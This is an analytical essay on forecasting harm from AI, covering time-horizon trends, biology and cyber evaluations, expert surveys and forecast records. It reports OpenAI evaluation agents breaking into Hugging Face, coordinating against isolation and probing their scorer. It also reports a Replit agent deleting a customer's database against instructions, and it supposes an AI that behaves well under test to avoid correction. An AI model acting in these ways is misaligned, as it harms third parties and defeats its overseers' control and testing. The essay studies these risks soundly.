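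In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished the attack, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 30 to over 99 per cent.

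The simulated network also had no defenders to notice a failed attempt, so failures had no consequences. On a real network, a failure may lead defenders to close the security gap. The attempts also may not be independent. For example, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The table shows how much such details change the result when the average success rate is 30 per cent.

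| Assumption | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, and failures cost nothing | 83% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign | 46% |
| 30% of targets always fall and the rest never do, with one target attacked five times | 30% |
| The same targets, with a different one attacked each time | 83% |

An attacker who doesn't care which target falls is thus in a much better position than one who needs a particular target.

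The user must also be able to recognise a success. The user can test a program by running it, but five plans for a political campaign may all look convincing. If the user can't tell which of five answers are right and picks one at random, the chance of success is back to 30 per cent.

### The biology trial

Laboratory work often meets neither condition, because a failed experiment can waste weeks and a beginner may not know what went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent of participants (about four people) completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five) in the other group.

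The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with models having no effect or more than doubling the success rate.

It is strong evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 let beginners carry out such work reliably. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad suggestion before spending a week on it. It also shows why high scores on written biology questions don't establish the threshold step, since the participants had to do the work with their hands.

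### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited evidence for the trend step is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR collected software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score, and paid professionals to complete many of them. It runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The curve can be written as

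P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works. The people METR paid were new to each task, so someone who knows the project may finish an eight-hour task in much less time.

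| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. They predate a March 2026 correction to the method. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and put it at 16 hours or more.

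A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most work. METR also reports the 80 per cent horizon, which is about four hours for Mythos Preview. If b = 1, the formula puts the 80 per cent horizon at a quarter of the 50 per cent one, which fits these figures. The same curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at h/99, or just under ten minutes for a model with a 16-hour horizon. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, since measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The 50 per cent horizon may be the relevant one for an attacker who can try again, but handing a model the controls of a power station would require a success rate far above 99 per cent.

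The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. When METR fitted only models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days. Depending on which of these rates a forecast uses, the 3.4 doublings from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take between about 10 and 22 months.

### Why recent values are unreliable

METR warns that its set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The January 2026 version has only 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The best models also solve most of the tasks, so a few results can change their estimated horizons a lot.

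ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons were much less stable, rising by 28 to 47 per cent when he counted people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. He couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to faster people, which could also change the doubling time.

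A more basic problem is that doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. The newsletter Understanding AI calculates that GPT-5 could handle tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, since the horizon went from two seconds to about three hours. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Part of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore took less improvement than METR's chart suggests. This doesn't explain the later rise from one hour to twelve, because in that range each doubling of human time adds a similar amount of difficulty.

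METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The measured trend is relevant to forecasts of harm that depend on breaking into computers, where success is easy to check, but it is much less informative about harms that depend on strategy.

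### From test tasks to real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of how staff at AI companies use models. He finds that, even after an adjustment in the models' favour, they succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

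OpenAI's agents can handle much longer tasks at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. So they complete nearly half of three-hour tasks but reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about a quarter of an hour. The first length is roughly eleven times the second, whereas the corresponding ratio for METR's tasks is about four.

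A likely reason is that real work mixes very different tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If agents usually fail at some kinds of short task, their overall success rate can't reach 80 per cent. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that companies can't yet leave most research to agents, but weaker evidence that the agents' strongest abilities are growing slowly.

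Epoch AI found similar limits when it gave six models tasks that its own employees do. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The trend could still steepen if AI systems speed up research on their successors, and this possibility prompted much of the alarm of November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025, an internal index of test scores had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still directed the work.

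Outsiders can't check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but such estimates can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20 per cent. Tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging the time they save.

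### The Hugging Face incident

Ability leads to harm only if the system has access and the safeguards fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

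The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who blame the incident on "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI and see no sign of an emerging superintelligence. They think people misread such incidents because systems that talk like us seem to have minds like ours. Even if they are right, the incident still supports the forecast at the access and safeguards steps, which require only that capable agents get out of a test and that nobody stops them in time.

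One incident can't show how often such incidents will happen. Companies also respond to failures. OpenAI's staff recorded 77 per cent more weeks of work on safety and alignment in September than in January, and the growth was faster after the incident. A forecast will overstate the danger if it assumes that safeguards stay the same while ability grows, but there is no better reason to assume that safeguards will always catch up.

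### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against forecasts of sudden harm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Invention can be fast while the other two steps take decades, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until about forty years after the first power stations, when owners rearranged the buildings to suit the motors.

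Errors slow this down. Hospitals, banks and regulators demand evidence that takes years to collect, when a mistake can kill someone or cost a fortune. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Gary Marcus says in The Week that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again.

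They also distinguish ability from power. A system can only do what its access allows, however clever it is, and engineers already know how to limit permissions, keep logs and build in shutdowns. Against misuse, they would put most defences outside the model. A model can't determine whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the number of recipients. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers, for instance to find flaws in their own software first.

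This is a strong argument about harms that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or the gradual loss of control over an economy. It applies less well to attackers, who don't need a regulator's approval. Adoption inside AI companies is also fast: the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. And the ordinary precautions failed at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had strong reasons to apply them. Narayanan and Kapoor's position allows for some failures, but it depends on people usually learning from them before one becomes a catastrophe.

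### Forecasts that failed

People have extended technological trends too far before. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in the early 1900s that coal production kept doubling. He turned this into a law of acceleration, which he also applied to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

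Adams assumed that the doubling would continue, and he treated coal as a measure of something quite different. Forecasts of harm from time horizons risk both mistakes. A doubling quantity often follows an S-shaped curve that later levels off, and the early part gives almost no warning. If the curve will level off at a height K, its value x at any moment is

x = (the exponential it resembles) × (1 − x/K)

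A logistic curve at a tenth of its final height is only 10 per cent below the exponential it resembles early on. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 could be too low by a factor of 2.3, so a 10 per cent difference would be too small to detect. METR reports no sign of a slowdown, so it doesn't try to estimate a ceiling.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that the next one takes over and keeps overall progress exponential. Fisher and Severini object to his treating this pattern as inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more cautious claim, which depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible. He thinks both are likely but neither is certain.

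Famous failures are a poor guide to how often such forecasts fail, because people remember the embarrassing failures. Forecasters can also underestimate progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts for software much too conservative, though she also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

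### Trends and thought experiments

Extrapolation works only for things someone has already measured. In the essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that larger systems will differ in kind from current ones. Uranium, for example, starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together, so someone who measured only small lumps would have no trend from which to predict one.

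His main evidence from machine learning was four cases in which scale had brought a new kind of behaviour. He admits in an appendix that extrapolating from four cases is "pretty sketchy", and looks to other sciences, such as biology, to see how common such changes are. He finds them very common. But people write about the cases where an increase in quantity produced a new kind of behaviour, and seldom about the many where it didn't, so this survey probably overstates the rate.

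Most people picture future AI as either a better version of current systems or something like a person. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Steinhardt recommends also imagining a system that pursues some goal extremely well and asking what it would do. If its goal differed from its developers' goal, for example, it might behave perfectly during tests so that nobody would change it. No trend in test scores would reveal this, because the scores would be excellent.

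Thought experiments can identify a danger before anyone has observed it, but they don't show when it will occur or how likely it is. They also leave out how developers train networks, and those details may make the imagined system unlikely. Steinhardt therefore disagrees with people who rely mostly on thought experiments, and argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems can teach us a lot about later ones.

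The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both trends and thought experiments as forecasting methods. For years, researchers had seen small systems exploit the way they were scored, so agents trying to understand a scorer were not very surprising. But tests of a single agent could not have shown hundreds of agents joining one attack. Trends are most useful for forecasting the first steps from ability to harm. It is harder to measure whether a safeguard will hold against a system more capable than any that exists, so forecasters have to rely more on thought experiments for that.

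### Harm from unreliability itself

Some harm requires no further progress in AI. Courts have fined lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's working database after he had told it to change nothing. Errors caused the damage in these cases, so today's failures are direct evidence of the risk.

A more reliable system can still make more errors in total if people use it more. A system that makes a million decisions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong makes a thousand errors a day. If it becomes ten times as reliable but people use it a hundred times as much, it makes ten thousand errors a day. Its errors are also less independent than those of a thousand employees. If many hospitals use the same model, they may all get the same unusual case wrong.

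Human checking is the usual safeguard against mistakes, but it gets harder as errors get rarer. Someone whose assistant is wrong one time in ten will keep looking for mistakes. After a thousand correct answers in a row, most people will stop reading closely, and they may give the system more dangerous work.

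## What do experts forecast, and how accurate have they been?

Nobody can measure the later steps by which an AI's abilities could lead to catastrophe, so forecasts of the whole sequence depend mostly on judgement. Several organisations have surveyed experts, and enough time has passed to check some of the older forecasts.

### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 of them and 15 per cent answered, according to its *FAQ*. In December 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and 10 per cent answered, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 responses. It published the results in September 2026, but the opinions predate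 DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and every later model.

AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, included a survey in its report on the future of the field. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 475 people answered, of whom 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about once a month. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy when the institute announced it (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The roughly 60 superforecasters were selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

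| Survey | Question | Main result | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | When will machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? | Median 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same question about tasks | 50% chance by 2042 | |
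| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same question about extinction | Median 10% | Mean 18.3% |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | If most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that happen? | Median expert: 50% chance by 2050 | 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

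The means for extinction are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts also asked two other, slightly different versions of the extinction question. When it pooled the answers to all three versions from December 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

Experts disagree just as widely on less dramatic questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81 per cent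 and another quarter gave at most 30 per cent.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in December 2024 the forecasts were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large, but it can't come from asking different kinds of people, because AI Impacts assigns respondents to questions at random. The change of wording therefore moved the forecast by 56 years, while the forecast for tasks moved by only 19 years between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

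AAAI asked how AGI might arrive, without specifying a date. Someone who doubts that scaling current approaches will produce AGI can still expect AGI soon if they expect a new idea. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small online poll of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. In that poll, 66 per cent thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4 per cent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. Because these shares add up to more than 100 per cent, at least 18 per cent must have given both answers.

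The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. The 76 per cent who doubted that scaling would work may have been rejecting the narrow claim about pretraining, the broad claim that allows reinforcement learning and written reasoning, or both.

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Someone who holds both median views gives AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 per cent between those years. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

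Even the Forecasting Research Institute once described one of its results misleadingly. In 2025 it gave panelists three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' answer for the fastest scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented as the chance of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording after readers objected. A forecaster who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" and 77 per cent "moderate" would answer 23 per cent while being sure that "rapid" would lose the vote.

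The form in which people state a probability can affect their answers even more. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own surveys, since a researcher who means 0.0001 per cent would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. It is probably right that the typical respondent doesn't mean a tiny number, but the experiment suggests that many people have no settled estimate.

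In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open question. The response rate was 4 per cent. This result is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, because a person can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation or jobs.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to estimate the risk of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The institute rewarded them for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023.

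| Event | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms by 2100 that AGI exists | 75% | 87% |

The AI experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The two groups gave similar probabilities that AGI will arrive this century (75 and 87 per cent), so disagreement about that can't explain most of the gap. The experts expected AGI sooner, but their figures are rough because only five AI specialists answered that question.

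### Forecasts that were too slow

The tournament also included questions that resolved within a few years. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first accuracy results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than AI experts. Superforecasters had given a 7 per cent chance that AI would score as high on the MMLU exam questions as the best models did by June 2025, while AI experts had given 25 per cent. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, superforecasters had given 9 per cent and AI experts 21 per cent.

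They did worst on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by that year, and AI experts 8.6 per cent. A common measure of such errors is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The superforecasters' Olympiad forecast scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Across all resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

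Later forecasts from the institute's panel have also been too low. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80 per cent time horizon on METR's tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but METR added Claude Mythos Preview before it closed. The institute gives that model's horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, while METR's own page gives about four hours. Within three weeks, the longest horizon had therefore nearly reached the level predicted for eight months later, by the institute's figure, or passed it, by METR's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

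The Millennium Prize question may also have resolved early, because the Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven prize problems. If OpenAI's solution is correct, AI reached the milestone in 2026, 14 years before the deadline. That would be consistent with a forecast of 60 per cent by 2040, but few people who gave that forecast can have expected a solution so soon.

### Forecasts that were too fast

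*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. Its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues included many numerical predictions so that they could check them later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they found that progress on the measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and happen in the spring of 2029.

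The AI Futures Project graded its own work, but the result is unflattering enough to be credible. Among other errors, the group overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It explains that METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, had not yet come out.

A scenario also differs from a forecast. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, told the AXRP podcast in August 2026 that the scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication it no longer was, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In November, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

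Kokotajlo had gained his reputation with a 2021 blog post about the next five years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls the post almost entirely right, but he also worked on *AI 2027* and isn't a neutral judge. The errors he lists include two events that the post predicted too late. It expected the US to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The post also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. It is good evidence that someone could foresee much of what happened, but weaker evidence of skill than a tournament result, because many people wrote about the future in 2021 and readers remember the post that came true.

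Other people made much bolder predictions that failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 and grades it mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. One failure doesn't show that 60 per cent was the wrong probability, since 40 per cent of well-calibrated forecasts at that level should fail.

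Professional forecasters can also overestimate progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a group that forecast scores for 2025 tended to predict scores that were too high, though the writer doesn't think the group as a whole should change its views much as a result. So forecasts made in 2022 for 2025 were too low, some made close to 2025 were too high, and those made in spring 2026 were too low again. The forecasters differed each time, but readers can't correct for these errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

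### From test scores to catastrophe

Accurately forecasting test scores is little evidence that a person's estimate of catastrophic risk is right. The institute found no clear relation between tournament participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected.

One reason is that test scores don't measure access, safeguards or how governments respond. People can agree on future scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with the company Mechanize, which expects human-level AI later than Lifland does, partly because it trusts benchmarks less as a guide to human-level AI.

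Several correct forecasts about scores may also count as only one success. If a new training method raises scores in mathematics, programming and science together, anyone who expected fast progress will be right about all three.

Catastrophe forecasts are almost impossible to score unless the catastrophe happens. Suppose the century ends without human extinction from AI. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.62 per cent and the AI experts 97 per cent, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters would be 99.62/97, or about 1.03. If the less extreme catastrophe, in which at least 10 per cent of humanity dies, did not happen either, the ratio for that forecast would be 1.11. Even after a 78-year wait, ratios this close to 1 would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters had the better estimates.

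Short-term accuracy does matter when a low estimate of risk depends on slow progress. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. Anyone who expected little danger before 2030 because AGI seemed unlikely by then should take the wrong forecasts of test scores seriously, but those errors don't give someone who expects rapid progress and trusts the safeguards a reason to change their mind.

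### Who is an expert on which question?

Surveys get different answers partly because they recruit different people. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that the conference they attended affected every forecast. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents to an influential earlier survey were among the hundred most cited AI researchers, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. The AGI group was also the most willing to respond and typically gave earlier dates.

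The effect is even stronger among people who choose to attend an event about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent for extinction or a similar disaster. In 2023, AI researchers gave 16.2 per cent in answer to a nearly identical question.

AI Impacts tries to avoid such selection by writing to every author it can find and not mentioning risk in the invitation. It also checked the 2023 answers of people who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. But it also means the figure doesn't depend on having studied the question,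 which makes it harder to treat as an expert finding. The survey probably also underrepresents the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

Researchers who publish in machine learning have evidence about why models fail and which methods might help. Staff at the leading companies also see models before release, though they have money and reputation at stake. Neither group learns much from this work about how fast hospitals adopt software or whether a beginner could grow a virus. Economists have studied the first question, and biologists can judge the second better. Superforecasters have shown that they can weigh evidence on unfamiliar subjects, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year.

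Some studies define experts more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepted people with two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and let them nominate themselves. This definition suits a study of many kinds of harm, because no single profession covers them all. No profession has a record of correctly estimating the probability that AI causes human extinction, so a job title can show only which parts of the question a person knows about.

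## Why do well-informed experts still disagree?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun considers the probability of such a catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent.

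### Capability and danger

People who argue about AI often conflate how capable the systems will become with how dangerous that would be. The table places some prominent people by their public statements, mostly from 2023 to early 2026.

| | Fears catastrophe or other severe harm | Mostly unworried about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Methods close to today's could reach human level fairly soon | Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio | Ray Kurzweil |
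| Today's methods need major new ideas, or will change society slowly | Gary Marcus, Ilya Sutskever | LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. He also signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as did Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and is optimistic about the result.

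Marcus doubts that scaling will produce AGI, but in March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That month he argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that mediocre, unreliable systems can do great damage if people use them widely. Sutskever thinks the field needs new ideas, but he expects a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years and regards its power as the main problem.

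LeCun also expects human-level AI eventually. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, he said in 2024 that it would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. He wants to build it from systems that learn abstract models of the world by observing it. Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts that language models understand as people do, argued alongside him in a 2023 public debate that AI is not an existential threat. Narayanan and Kapoor fit the table less well because they mainly doubt that new abilities will change the economy quickly.

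Eliezer Yudkowsky could go in either cell on the left. He argued in a 2025 book with Nate Soares that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. That claim doesn't depend on text predictors becoming superintelligent.

Marcus and LeCun largely agree about the limits of language models but disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei and Kurzweil both expect rapid progress but differ about how much to fear it. Evidence about whether scaling works would not settle either disagreement.

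### An experiment in disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an unusually thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about how dangerous AI is. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. In the institute's 2022 tournament, all eleven had given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the organisers chose people who had explained their forecasts well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected this group to give AI more than a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and found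 some of its members through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

An existential catastrophe meant extinction or an almost permanent collapse. Collapse meant at least a million years with either a population below a million or a world economy below a trillion dollars a year.

The participants debated in an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a call with someone from the concerned group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read arguments for taking the risk seriously, and most attended question sessions with specialists. All figures in the table are medians.

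| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
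| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

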